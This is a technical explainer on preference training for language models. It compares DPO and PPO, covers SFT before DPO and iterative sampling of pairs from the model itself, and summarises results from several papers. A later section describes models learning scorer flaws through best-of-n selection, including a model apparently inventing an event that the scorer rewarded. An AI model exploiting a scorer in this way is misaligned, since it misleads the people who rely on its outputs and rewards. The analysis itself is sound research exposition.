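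Xu and colleagues generalise the example by proving that any policy PPO can produce from a reward model fitted to the pairs also minimises the DPO loss, but that the DPO loss has other minimisers that PPO cannot produce.

The theorem depends on the zero in the table. Language models compute probabilities with a softmax, which exponentiates the network's raw scores and divides each result by their sum, so no response has a probability of zero. Suppose the reference model gives $y_3$ a probability of 0.001 instead. Training on the one pair doesn't constrain the reward model's score for $y_3$, which might be one unit above its score for $y_1$. At a beta of 0.1, the best policy under that reward then chooses $y_3$ about 98% of the time. With no zeros, every policy is optimal for some reward function, and that function fits the labels exactly as well as the policy does under DPO. The pair therefore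 doesn't determine the probability of $y_3$ under either method. If PPO handles such gaps better, the reason must be how the networks generalise or how training proceeds.

### Whether training would get there

There is another objection to the example. A minimiser of the loss matters only if training can reach it, and ordinary training can't lift a probability of exactly zero. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization*, derive a formula that shows why. They assume that each whole response has its own score, that a softmax converts the scores to probabilities, and that changing one score leaves the others alone. A small DPO update then changes the probability of response $y_i$ by

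$$\Delta\pi(y_i) = \gamma\,\pi(y_i)\Big(w_i - \sum_j w_j\,\pi(y_j)\Big)$$

Here $\gamma$ sets the size of the step and $w_i$ is the net push from the data on $y_i$. With one pair at the start of training, $w_i$ is 0.5 for the preferred response, −0.5 for the rejected one and 0 for every uncovered response. The change is proportional to the response's current probability, so a response with zero probability stays at zero.

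The probability of an uncovered response does change if it starts above zero, because the sum in the formula affects every response. Suppose the model starts with probabilities of 0.1 for the preferred response, 0.6 for the rejected one and 0.3 for an uncovered one. The sum is 0.5 × 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = −0.25. The rejected response loses 0.15γ, and the preferred and uncovered responses gain 0.075γ each, so half of the lost probability goes to a response that nobody judged. If the preferred response starts at 0.6 and the rejected one at 0.1, the sum is positive and the uncovered response loses probability.

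Even in the unfavourable case, this doesn't lead to the bad minimiser when the scores are independent. The probability of the uncovered response rises from 0.30 to a peak of about 0.38, then falls as the preferred response's score keeps growing, and the model ends up producing the preferred response.

According to Theorem 4.1 in Pan and colleagues' paper, a DPO update leaves the probability of a good response unchanged if that response is missing from the data. This seems to contradict both the calculation above and Xu's warning. The proof treats each response's log-probability, relative to the reference model, as a free number and updates only those that appear in the data, without rescaling the resulting probabilities to sum to one. In the example that starts from 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, raising the preferred log-probability by 0.1 and lowering the rejected one by 0.1 gives a total of 0.953.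 Rescaling lifts the uncovered response from 0.300 to 0.315. The theorem is therefore exact for unnormalised scores, but for a softmax it is exact only when the covered responses' gains and losses in probability balance.

The claim does hold in a weaker form, because DPO never directly raises or lowers the probability of a response missing from the dataset. This supports Pan's advice to include good responses of the kind a developer wants. Another of the paper's results supports it too. When the two responses in each pair are drawn independently, the ideal DPO policy multiplies each response's reference probability by a power of the ratio between how often it appears as preferred and how often as rejected. For a response that appears on neither side, that ratio is zero divided by zero, so the data don't determine its probability.

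Ma's formula also shows that the softmax can't explain much harm from off-distribution pairs. If the preferred response has a probability of 0.0001 and the rejected one 0.0003, the sum is only −0.0001, and the responses the model normally writes hardly change in probability. Real networks differ from the formula because their responses share parameters. DPO still requires a large change in the log-probabilities of the two improbable responses, and changing the parameters to achieve this also affects everything else the model writes.

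Xu and colleagues tested DPO with shared parameters in a small simulation. The policy was a small neural network, and each of the eight prompts had a different correct response among eight possible ones. The dataset covered only some of the comparisons. DPO raised the probability of one uncovered response from 0.11 to 0.23. The objection about zeros doesn't apply here, since that response started above zero. The reward model also overrated some uncovered responses, but PPO kept their probabilities low and learned the correct answers. The simulation illustrates the effect but doesn't measure how common it is, and an uncovered response that gains probability may be a good one.

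### Safety data on Llama 2

The same paper reports experiments on real preference data, using Llama 2 and Code Llama. The results are from 2024 and the models are now several generations old, but few studies have varied the starting model so directly.

One set of experiments used SafeRLHF, a dataset of over 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu's team preferred the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. The starting model was Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers. In the table, separate scoring models judged helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness is relative to a model that the creators of SafeRLHF released.

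| Training | Helpfulness | Safety rate |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | −2.62 | 41.6% |
| DPO from the Alpaca model | −4.19 | 55.4% |
| SFT on safe responses, then DPO | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Same, minus pairs with two unsafe responses | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Same, minus pairs with two safe responses as well | −2.86 | 95.8% |
| DPO on newly sampled pairs, round 1 | −3.22 | 86.7% |
| DPO on newly sampled pairs, round 2 | −3.27 | 99.7% |
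| DPO on newly sampled pairs, round 4 | −2.96 | 99.9% |
| PPO from the Alpaca model | 1.69 | 99.5% |

Running SFT on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement to a smaller mismatch between the model and the data. But SFT on safe responses also teaches safety directly, so it might have raised the rate even if it didn't make DPO work better.

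An SFT-only baseline helps separate the two causes. Elsewhere the paper lists a Llama 2 model with a safety rate of 52.1% after SFT alone. The entry omits the training data, but this is probably the model trained on safe responses, since the Alpaca model scored 41.6%. If so, SFT alone accounts for 10.5 of the 16.4 points. DPO then added 13.8 points to the Alpaca model and 19.7 to the model trained on safe responses. A better match could explain the 5.9-point difference. Percentage points are a crude measure of each cause's contribution, but the head start seems to account for more of the gap.

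The filtering rows show that the pairs themselves caused much of the trouble. When both responses are unsafe, DPO still trains the model towards one of them. Removing those pairs improved both safety and helpfulness. Also removing the pairs with two safe responses raised safety to 95.8% but lowered helpfulness by 5.3 points, because the remaining pairs reward only safety. With PPO, the same filtering produced a model that often declined to answer.

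To create the newly sampled pairs, the team generated answers with the model that had been trained on safe responses and labelled them with a reward model. They then ran DPO and repeated the process with the latest model. The result matched PPO on safety but remained far less helpful. Sampling from the model is the main alternative to SFT for closing the gap, and the next section covers it.

PPO depended much less on the starting model. Its safety rate was 99.5% when it started from the Alpaca model and 99.6% when it started from the model trained on safe responses, though helpfulness rose from 1.69 to 4.47.

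Narrow coverage hurt both DPO and PPO in a test on HH-RLHF. Training on the full dataset raised the average score from an outside reward model from 0.532 to 0.615 with DPO and to 0.718 with PPO. With only one subset of the helpfulness dialogues, DPO reached 0.544 and PPO 0.602, so DPO lost about 86% of its gain and PPO 62%. Some of the loss may come from the subset having fewer pairs. Llama 2 wrote none of the responses in the full dataset, yet DPO on them clearly improved the model. When GPT-4 compared answers to 100 prompts, it preferred the DPO model's in 53 cases and the SFT model's in 16, with 31 ties.

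### Code

The differences look larger on programming problems. Xu's team tested models on APPS, a collection of problems with automatic tests, and measured the share of problems solved by at least one of five attempted programs. Code Llama 13B trained with DPO scored 0.24% when training started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started after SFT. With PPO, it scored 13.8% and 15.1% from the same starting points.

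Most of that difference also disappears against an SFT-only baseline. The paper gives the SFT model's scores separately for three levels of difficulty. Weighting them 1:3:1, which reproduces the reported average for PPO, gives about 12.7%, so DPO after SFT was about as good as SFT alone. The collapse when DPO started from the pretrained model is still informative, because DPO seems to have destroyed ability that the model already had. By the same weighting, the pretrained model solved about 8.5% of problems when its prompt included a few worked examples, though the prompts differ, so this score isn't strictly comparable with the one after DPO.

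Off-distribution pairs are less clearly to blame. For APPS, the team sampled five programs per problem from the model and used the tests to label them. When none passed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Many pairs therefore combined a dataset solution with one of the model's own failed programs, so only the preferred response was likely to be off-distribution.

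The pairs for CodeContests, a harder set of programming problems, come closer to the definition because the team built them from correct and incorrect programs supplied with the dataset. Code Llama 34B had 1,000 attempts per problem and could submit ten of them. The SFT model solved 15.2% of the test problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. After one pass over the pairs, the DPO model solved none and wrote meaningless fragments of code. DPO on the model's own samples solved only 3.2%. The team's pipeline runs SFT before preference training, so doing SFT first did not prevent the collapse. Later sections describe how negative gradients alone can cause such a collapse.

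DPO sometimes works on code. Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on LeetCode problems. SFT on correct solutions lowered the average share of tests passed from 20.9% to 18.8%. DPO on pairs of programs that the fine-tuned model had written then raised it to 30.2%.

### The recommendation

In DPO's original recipe, the reference model writes both responses in each pair. The responses in public datasets usually come from an unknown source instead, so Rafailov and colleagues recommend running SFT on the preferred responses before DPO to bring the reference model closer to that source.

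The fine-tuning services give similar advice. OpenAI recommends running SFT on the preferred responses, or a subset of them, before DPO in general, saying this gives DPO a stronger foundation. Together AI recommends the step only when the data are far from what the base model saw in pretraining, and describes DPO mainly as a way to polish a model that already works. The coverage argument fits Together AI's condition better, since SFT has little to change when the model already writes responses like those in the dataset. Neither company's guide gives figures.

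*Human or Synthetic?* (2026), a study of how to spend an annotation budget, also runs supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first as its standard procedure. It takes the SFT examples from the preferred side of the pairs, so the extra stage takes computing time but needs no new annotation. The resulting model then serves as the frozen reference.

It is easy to keep the wrong reference model after SFT. Suppose SFT raises the log-probability of a preferred couplet from −90 to −50 and that of its rejected counterpart from −95 to −65. If the new model is the reference, the pair starts with a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5. If the developer keeps the older model as the reference, the margin starts at 0.1 × (40 − 30) = 1.0 and the weight is 0.27. DPO then weights the pair as if it were partly learned, although SFT did not involve comparing the two responses.

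In this example, SFT also raises the probability of the rejected couplet, as it did for the rejected responses in Hong and colleagues' experiment. Some developers deliberately run SFT on both the chosen and rejected responses, for reasons given in the section on improbable rejected responses.

### Tests of the extra step

Matrenok and colleagues ran an unusually thorough test of whether SFT before DPO helps. They trained two models, Mistral 7B Instruct and a Llama 8B model that had been through Tülu 3's SFT stage, using DPO with and without a preceding round of SFT on the preferred responses. Both models had already learned to follow instructions, so the experiment tests an *additional* round of SFT on the new data. For each combination, they tried nine settings of beta and the learning rate and kept the best. The table shows scores from a reward model, corrected for length, on held-out prompts.

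| Model and dataset | Start | SFT only | DPO only | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 0.1518 | 0.1648 | 0.1780 | 0.1904 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 0.1598 | 0.1633 | 0.1775 | 0.1898 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.1294 | 0.1219 | 0.1455 | 0.1443 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 0.1348 | 0.1254 | 0.1379 | 0.1413 |

The responses in Magpie-Air come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, a stronger model than either starting model. Running SFT first clearly helped on this dataset. For Llama, the final improvement of 0.0124 is about the same as the gain from SFT alone, so DPO itself gained nothing from the better match. For Mistral, SFT alone added only 0.0035 but the final score rose by 0.0123, so the gain from SFT accounts for only part of the improvement.

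On UltraFeedback, SFT made both models worse. DPO then reversed nearly all of the drop for Llama, and Mistral ended slightly ahead of where DPO alone left it. This is better evidence for the matching argument than Xu's safety result, because the models started DPO with lower scores and still finished level or ahead. But the gaps are small, and each score comes from a single training run. The models that had SFT first were also trained on the preferred responses twice as often.

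The extra SFT step did lower the score when the pairs were sampled from the model. With UltraFeedback prompts and the best and worst of six samples as each pair, Llama scored 0.1493 without the step and 0.1451 with it. Those pairs already matched the model's output, so SFT had no mismatch to correct, and it made the model worse, which made the new samples worse too.

Whether SFT helps or harms depends heavily on the responses it imitates. SFT on UltraFeedback's own preferred responses lowered the Llama model's length-corrected AlpacaEval score from 18.1% to 9.8%. Pan and colleagues started with the same Tülu 3 model and also used UltraFeedback prompts, but they chose the best-scoring response from a larger pool that included other models' answers. Their SFT raised the AlpacaEval score from 12.7% to 35.8%. The training settings also differed, but the opposite results are consistent with the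 difference in response quality, which a later section examines.

Chat scores can also improve while performance on other tasks gets worse. When Pan's team ran SFT on the best responses to prompts from OpenAssistant, the model's AlpacaEval score rose from 12.7% to 18.7%. But its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 74.3 to 71.5, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 62.1 to 60.4. A developer who adds an SFT stage should therefore test the model between SFT and DPO on tasks outside the preference data.

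A developer who has yet to collect data must decide how to split the budget between SFT examples and preference pairs. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) assumed that both cost the same and compared ways of dividing a fixed number of examples, from SFT alone to preference training directly on the base model. SFT alone did best below 1,000 examples. With larger budgets, performance improved as the share of preference data grew. Someone with only a few hundred pairs should therefore try SFT alone on the preferred responses before adding DPO.

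## Pairs sampled from the model being trained

SFT narrows the gap between a model and its preference data by changing the model. A developer can also change the data, by having the model write the responses. In Rafailov and colleagues' original recipe this happens once, before training. Many developers now do it in rounds, a procedure known as iterative DPO:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current model.
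2. Score them with a reward model or another judge.
3. Pair the highest-scoring response, as the preferred one, with the lowest-scoring.
4. Train the model on these pairs with DPO.
5. Go back to the first step with the updated model, often with new prompts.

Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia answers "Canberra" 90% of the time and "Sydney" the rest. Two samples give a usable pair, one right answer and one wrong, 18% of the time, while eight samples include at least one of each 57% of the time. If the model is right 99% of the time, eight samples give a usable pair for only 8% of such prompts. The same is true if it is right 1% of the time. A model that never answers "Canberra" gives no usable pairs.

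The developer must also choose a reference model for each round. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta trained its Llama 3 models with several rounds of DPO at a beta of 0.1, and each round sampled from the latest model and used it as the reference. Every new pair then starts with a margin of 0. But beta limits only how far the model drifts within a round. If three rounds each make a response ten times more likely, it becomes a thousand times more likely overall.

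### Three things called on-policy

Strictly, sampling from the model being trained means that both responses in a pair come from the current model, which requires new samples after every update. Iterative DPO only approximates this, because the model changes during each round, so later updates use samples from an older version.

In a looser sense, both responses come from the *starting checkpoint*, the model as it was before preference training. A developer can then generate and score the whole dataset in one batch. Matrenok and colleagues call such pairs "off-policy" and use "offline" for responses that came with a dataset, which conflicts with the usage in most other papers.

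Sometimes only the rejected response comes from the model, and a person or a stronger model writes the preferred one. The negative gradient then acts on text that the model really produces, but the preferred response may still be very improbable. (A later section covers an experiment by Pan and colleagues with fixed preferred responses and freshly sampled rejected ones.)

### When fresh samples help

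According to Tajwar and colleagues, fresh samples help more when the model is initially unlikely to write good responses. Suppose a model's answers are about 200 words long and the judge always prefers the shorter one. Pairs sampled before training might compare a 180-word answer with a 220-word one. Training on them moves the model towards 180 words, but they include no answers of around 100 words. New pairs from the updated model might compare answers of 160 and 200 words, and the next ones 140 and 180. If the judge instead preferred answers of about 200 words, the first batch would already have contained them, and resampling would add little.

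The team tested this with three artificial tasks in which only length mattered:

| Task | Preferred response | Preference data | Effect of fresher samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min Length | The shorter one | Similar to the reference model's output | Faster learning, shorter answers |
| Mode Length | The one closer to the average length, 203 | Similar to the reference model's output | Almost none |
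| Skew Length | The shorter one | 95% of responses cut to a random, usually short length | Faster learning, with larger differences than in Min Length |

Most of these tests used PPO, with a reward model trained on the preference pairs. Each update used 64 responses, but the number sampled at a time varied from 64 to 256. When 64 were sampled at a time, every update used responses from the latest model, but when 256 were sampled, the model had already been updated three times before it trained on the last 64. Two other algorithms that sample from the model showed the same pattern, apart from some unstable runs.

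In the only comparison that involved DPO, training on newly sampled pairs worked better than training on the fixed dataset in Min Length and Skew Length, and about as well in Mode Length. This fits the account, but a simpler test with ten-token responses fits it less well, because new samples helped a method closely related to DPO even when the best responses were already likely.

The fresh samples brought no new human judgements, since the reward model had learned from the same pairs as ordinary DPO. Any gain therefore depends on the reward model scoring unfamiliar responses correctly. Length is easy to score, and the model can improve it gradually because it sometimes writes responses of a slightly better length. It can't learn a missing fact in this way. The claim that sampling helps most when good responses are improbable therefore holds only if the model can reach those responses through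 ones it already sometimes writes.

### Two stages

In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) trained five models for two rounds of DPO, using either UltraFeedback's responses or the model's own samples in each round. The preference model PairRM labelled all the pairs. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, in per cent.

| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B (SFT only) | Phi-2 | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Pythia 6.9B |
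|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6 | 8.1 | 5.8 | 5.4 | 1.8 |
| UltraFeedback | – | 27.7 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 1.3 |
| Own | – | 34.0 | 13.7 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 23.8 | 6.4 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6 | 33.3 | 4.9 | 7.7 | 2.0 |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 22.2 | 5.7 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| Own | Own | 44.5 | 19.2 | 5.6 | 5.8 | 2.2 |

Llama did best with its own samples in both rounds. Zephyr did best with UltraFeedback in the first round and its own samples in the second, scoring 14 points higher than with its own samples in both. The other three models gained more from UltraFeedback at every stage, but many of those differences are less than one point on a benchmark of 805 questions.

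The Zephyr result seems to contradict Tajwar's account. Good answers were improbable under the SFT model, yet training on its own samples helped less than training on UltraFeedback. One difference is that Sun's team sampled once per round, while Tajwar's resampled throughout training. Even the best samples from a weak model are weak, and two rounds may be too few for the model to improve much.

Sun and colleagues explain the results with two stages. During "preference injection", the model has learned little about the judge's preferences and needs diverse responses. During "preference fine-tuning", it needs high-quality ones. To separate the effects of diversity and quality from the effect of the responses' source, they also trained Zephyr on pairs sampled from Llama 3 8B Instruct, whose responses were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, the Llama pairs raised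 Zephyr's win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round of UltraFeedback, the Llama pairs raised it by 8.6 points, compared with 3.0 for more UltraFeedback.

Higher quality alone can't explain that reversal, so diversity may well matter early on. But UltraFeedback's responses come from several models of differing ability, so its pairs probably also have larger quality gaps, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of those gaps from the effect of diversity. It also involves only one model.

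To find out which stage a model is in, the team takes two of its own responses and two from the other dataset for each prompt. PairRM judges all four cross-comparisons. If the other dataset wins more of them overall, the model is in the first stage and should train on that dataset. Otherwise it should train on its own samples. Llama's responses won 62% of the comparisons before training, Zephyr's 40% and Phi-2's 23%. After a round on UltraFeedback, Zephyr's share rose to 66%. (The paper's formula for this score has the two sides reversed, but the results make sense only as the model's own share of wins.)

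The test picked the better source for 14 of the 15 combinations of model and starting point. The exception was Zephyr after a round of training on its own samples. Its score of 58% favoured another round on its own samples, but that added 5.5 points, while UltraFeedback added 8.5. The test failed more seriously with SLiC-HF, another loss function for preference pairs. Llama's score after a round on UltraFeedback again favoured its own samples, but training on them cut its win rate from 28.9% to 12.7%.

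The test doesn't measure diversity, even though diversity defines the first stage. The derivation starts from an ideal distribution in which better responses are more probable, and compares how closely the model and the other dataset resemble it. It then assumes that each source would always rank its own responses above the other's, so the result depends only on which source's responses PairRM ranks higher. In practice, the advice is to train on whichever source has better responses, and that works quite well without the theory of stages.

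### Pairs from a stronger model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined quality more directly in *InCo-DPO*. They sampled five responses per prompt, either from the model being trained or from the much stronger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and paired the responses that the reward model ArmoRM scored highest and lowest. The Qwen pairs gave clearly better results for a Mistral 7B model that had been only lightly fine-tuned. This model is closely related to Sun's Zephyr, so the two findings support each other but provide little evidence about other lightly trained models.

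Among the instruction-tuned models in the table below, the two larger ones did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2 with their own pairs, while Gemma 2 2B did about equally well with either kind:

| Trained model | Qwen pairs | Own pairs | Own pairs with a borrowed opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 46.9 | 48.1 | 50.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.8 | 68.4 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 50.7 | 50.4 | 56.1 |

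Sun's team trained the same Llama model, and its own samples led by 6.3 points after one round, compared with 1.2 here. UltraFeedback's responses are from 2023 and mostly much weaker than Qwen's, so the advantage of a model's own samples may shrink when the other responses are good. However, the two teams also used different scorers. Using responses from a strong model doesn't guarantee good results either. Gemma 2 9B scored only 57.2% after training on pairs from Athene-70B, another large model.

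To measure how far a response is from what the model would write, Wang and colleagues use a consistency weight from earlier work:

$$w(x,y) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\sum_v \pi_\theta(v\mid x,y_{<t})^2}\right)$$

The denominator is the average probability of a token sampled from the model at that position. If the model has two options with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, the denominator is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The more likely token then has a ratio of 1.21 and the other has a ratio of 0.52. A long response sampled from such a model has a weight of about 0.94. Unlike a total log-probability, the weight therefore corrects for length and for how uncertain the model is. Llama's own samples had a weight of 1.01, and Qwen's responses had a weight of 0.60.

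In the compromise shown in the table's last column, Qwen writes only the first two, four or eight tokens of each response, and the model being trained writes the rest. For Gemma 2 9B, this raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of Qwen's full responses, while the consistency weight fell only from 0.91 to 0.90. Some of the improvement in win rate may come from tuning, because the team tuned the training settings for this method but took the settings for the model's own pairs from earlier work.

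### Replacing a tenth of the pairs

A model's own samples can also supplement an existing dataset. Pan and colleagues started with the Tülu 3 SFT model and pairs built from UltraFeedback prompts. For 10% or 20% of the prompts, they sampled eight responses from the SFT model and paired the best with the original preferred response. Their main text describes the model's response as rejected, but the algorithm in the appendix treats it as preferred if it scores higher.

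| Preferred responses in the dataset | No own samples | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good (average score −0.93) | 34.5 | 39.4 | 39.2 |
| Poor (average score −4.18) | 25.8 | 27.7 | 27.4 |

When the preferred responses were good, replacing a tenth of the pairs raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by 4.9 points, and replacing another tenth added nothing. When they were poor, the score rose by only 1.9 points, and even that is probably too high. The baseline of 25.8 matches the score of another dataset in the paper, which has worse preferred responses. The dataset whose preferred responses do average −4.18 scored 26.7, and using that as the baseline would reduce the gain to 1.0.

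Pan's team concludes that a model's own samples amplify good data but can't compensate for bad data. The chat results fit this conclusion. On other benchmarks, the good dataset gave mixed results. The mathematics score rose from 80.8 to 82.2, but the truthfulness score fell from 58.6 to 56.7.

### Six settings compared

Matrenok and colleagues treated the source of the pairs as something to tune. They compared three sources, each with and without the extra round of SFT described in the previous section, which makes six settings. The sources were the dataset's own pairs, the best and worst of six samples from the model before DPO, and two of those six samples picked at random and ranked by ArmoRM. These are the length-corrected ArmoRM scores after DPO without the extra SFT:

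| Model and prompts | Dataset pairs | Best and worst of six | Two at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 0.1780 | 0.1706 | 0.1716 |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 0.1775 | 0.1777 | 0.1795 |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 0.1455 | 0.1493 | 0.1489 |
| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 0.1379 | 0.1484 | 0.1449 |

The models' own samples worked better than the dataset pairs on UltraFeedback, whose responses were worse than what the models already wrote. On Magpie-Air, whose responses came from a stronger model, the dataset pairs were better for Llama and about equal for Mistral. After SFT on Magpie-Air's preferred responses, Llama scored 0.1904 with dataset pairs and 0.1903 and 0.1922 with the two kinds of its own samples. SFT had presumably taught Llama to write more like the stronger model, so its own samples became about as useful as the dataset pairs.

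The UltraFeedback result is confounded because ArmoRM labelled the models' own samples and also graded the final models, but did not label UltraFeedback's original pairs. Training on the models' own samples may have scored higher partly because it fitted the models to ArmoRM's scoring. On Magpie-Air, where ArmoRM labelled all the pairs, the models' own samples had no clear advantage.

### Errors in the scorer, and samples that are too alike

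Sampling five responses to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts means generating and scoring 320,000 responses every round. In practice, that is too many for human raters, so the quality of the pairs depends on an automatic scorer.

Picking the best of several samples also selects for the scorer's mistakes. Suppose 5% of a model's responses contain a flaw that the scorer rates above everything else. With six samples per prompt, 26% of prompts will have at least one flawed response, so about a quarter of the pairs train the model towards the flaw. The flaw is then more common in the next round's samples. Matrenok and colleagues saw a similar problem with response length. ArmoRM's training was meant to remove its bias towards long answers, but the bias returned on responses unlike those in UltraFeedback.

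An example from Wang and colleagues shows how hard such errors can be to spot. A prompt asked for a specific event, and the model declined to give one. When Qwen supplied the opening words "A few years ago", the model described an event in detail and received a higher reward. If the model made the event up, the scorer rewarded the invention.

The samples may also be too similar to teach much. Developers can make them more varied by raising the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random sampling is. When Wang's team raised it from 0.5 to 0.8 for continuations of Qwen's openings, the average difference in reward between the two responses grew from 0.0148 to 0.0162, while the consistency weight fell from 0.91 to 0.86. The AlpacaEval 2 score was highest at a temperature of 0.7, at 72.4%, compared with 70.9% at 0.5 and 70.6% at 0.8. Those differences are small, but they fit a trade-off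 between reward difference and consistency. Pairs of near-identical responses can also do harm (see the section on falling preferred probabilities).

### Letting the model score its own samples

A developer who has already run DPO could score new samples with the trained model's implicit reward instead of a separate reward model. The preferred response would be the one whose log-probability has increased most relative to the reference model.

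Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, tested how well such scores generalize to new data. They trained explicit reward models and DPO models on the same pairs, then measured how often each ranked the preferred response above the rejected one. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the two were equally good: the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, it was more accurate in over 90%. Across the paper's tests on unfamiliar data, the accuracy of the DPO models' implicit reward was 3% lower on average and 7% lower at worst.

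Iterative DPO produces this kind of unfamiliar data because the responses change as the model does. The implicit reward again did worse when Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's prompts but replaced the responses with those of Llama 3 models, and when they kept the summarisation task but switched from Reddit posts to news articles. One proposed explanation is that telling good responses from bad is easier than learning to write good ones, and DPO has to do both with the same probabilities.

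The difference carried over to training. A 2-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 10.1% on AlpacaEval after DPO on UltraFeedback. Two more rounds on its own samples raised this to 13.9% when an explicit reward model scored the samples, but only to 11.1% when the implicit reward was used. With either scorer, the second of these rounds added at most 0.3 points.

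## How good the preferred response must be, and how far ahead

A developer with several scored responses to each prompt can try to improve the preferred responses by using a stronger model or drawing more samples. Widening the quality gap is easier, since the developer only has to pick a worse response to reject.

Two papers from 2025 seem to give opposite advice about whether the quality of the preferred response or its lead over the rejected one matters more. Pan and colleagues conclude that the quality of the preferred response largely decides the outcome and that the rejected response matters much less. Geng and colleagues conclude that a quality gap, which they call a "delta", is enough to improve the model even when both responses are no better than what it already writes. They call this the delta learning hypothesis. Both teams trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3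 model after SFT but before DPO, so the starting model doesn't explain the disagreement.

### The model that minimises the loss

Pan's team asks which model would minimise the DPO loss if the dataset were unlimited. For a given prompt, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the frequency of response $y$ among preferred responses and $\pi_l(y)$ its frequency among rejected ones. The team assumes that the two responses in each pair are drawn independently.

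The answer follows from considering two responses, $a$ and $b$. The dataset prefers $a$ to $b$ with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and $b$ to $a$ with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$. As in the earlier example with a hundred raters, the loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)$ equals the share of these records in which $a$ wins, which happens at

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)}{\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)}$$

The margin is also $\beta(\Delta_a - \Delta_b)$, where $\Delta$ is a response's change in log-probability since the reference model. Both conditions hold for every pair at once if $\Delta_y$ equals $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_w(y)}{\pi_l(y)}$ plus a constant. The ideal model is therefore

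$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The preferred and rejected responses are not independent when a judge compares them and picks the winner, because whether a response wins depends on the other one. They are independent when a fixed rule always prefers one model's response to another's, which is how Geng's team built most of its pairs. The formula therefore fits Geng's experiments better than many of Pan's own.

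Suppose the reference model answers "Canberra" 70% of the time and "Sydney" otherwise. The preferred responses come from a model that is right 60% of the time, and the rejected ones come from a model that is right 50% of the time. The ratio in the formula is 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 for "Canberra" and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for "Sydney". At a beta of 1, the odds of a correct answer grow by a factor of 1.5 and accuracy rises to 78%. At a beta of 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of $1.5^{10}$, about 58, and accuracy rises to 99%. SFT on the preferred responses would lower the model's accuracy towards 60%.

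Pan and colleagues instead infer from the formula that DPO can't be expected to produce responses much better than the preferred ones. If beta is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, the ideal model is exactly $\pi_w$, the source of the preferred responses. But their experiments use a beta of 0.1, where the formula imposes no such limit.

They also argue that the rejected responses often matter little. If the preferred source answers "Sydney" only 1% of the time, the ratio for "Sydney" is 0.02 when the rejected source gives that answer 50% of the time and 0.0125 when it gives it 80% of the time. Either ratio nearly eliminates "Sydney" because the preferred source rarely makes the mistake. The rejected source matters a great deal when the preferred source is right only 60% of the time. If the rejected source is also right 60% of the time, the model learns nothing. If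 the rejected source is right 70% of the time, the ideal model's accuracy at a beta of 0.1 falls below 3%.

### Changing one response at a time

To test this, Pan's team gathered responses to prompts from UltraFeedback and OpenAssistant, scored them with a reward model, and kept five per prompt, ranging from best to worst. They built one set of datasets that always used the best response as the preferred one and varied the rejected one, and another that always rejected the worst and varied the preferred one. The table shows the UltraFeedback results, averaged over three training runs. The last column averages the four other benchmarks, which cover knowledge, instruction-following, truthfulness and school mathematics.

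| Preferred (score) | Rejected (score) | Gap | AlpacaEval | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 65.0 |
| Best (−0.93) | Worst (−8.54) | 7.6 | 36.5 | 71.2 |
| Best (−0.93) | Low (−4.90) | 4.0 | 34.5 | 69.9 |
| Best (−0.93) | Medium (−4.18) | 3.3 | 34.2 | 69.9 |
| Best (−0.93) | High (−3.22) | 2.3 | 33.6 | 69.1 |
| High (−3.22) | Worst (−8.54) | 5.3 | 30.9 | 70.4 |
| Medium (−4.18) | Worst (−8.54) | 4.4 | 26.7 | 68.6 |
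| Low (−4.90) | Worst (−8.54) | 3.6 | 25.8 | 68.3 |

On AlpacaEval, changing the rejected response moves the score by at most 2.9 points, while changing the preferred one moves it by 10.7. One dataset pairs the best response with a low-quality one, and another pairs a low-quality response with the worst. The gap between preferred and rejected responses is similar in both, yet the models trained on them score 8.7 points apart.

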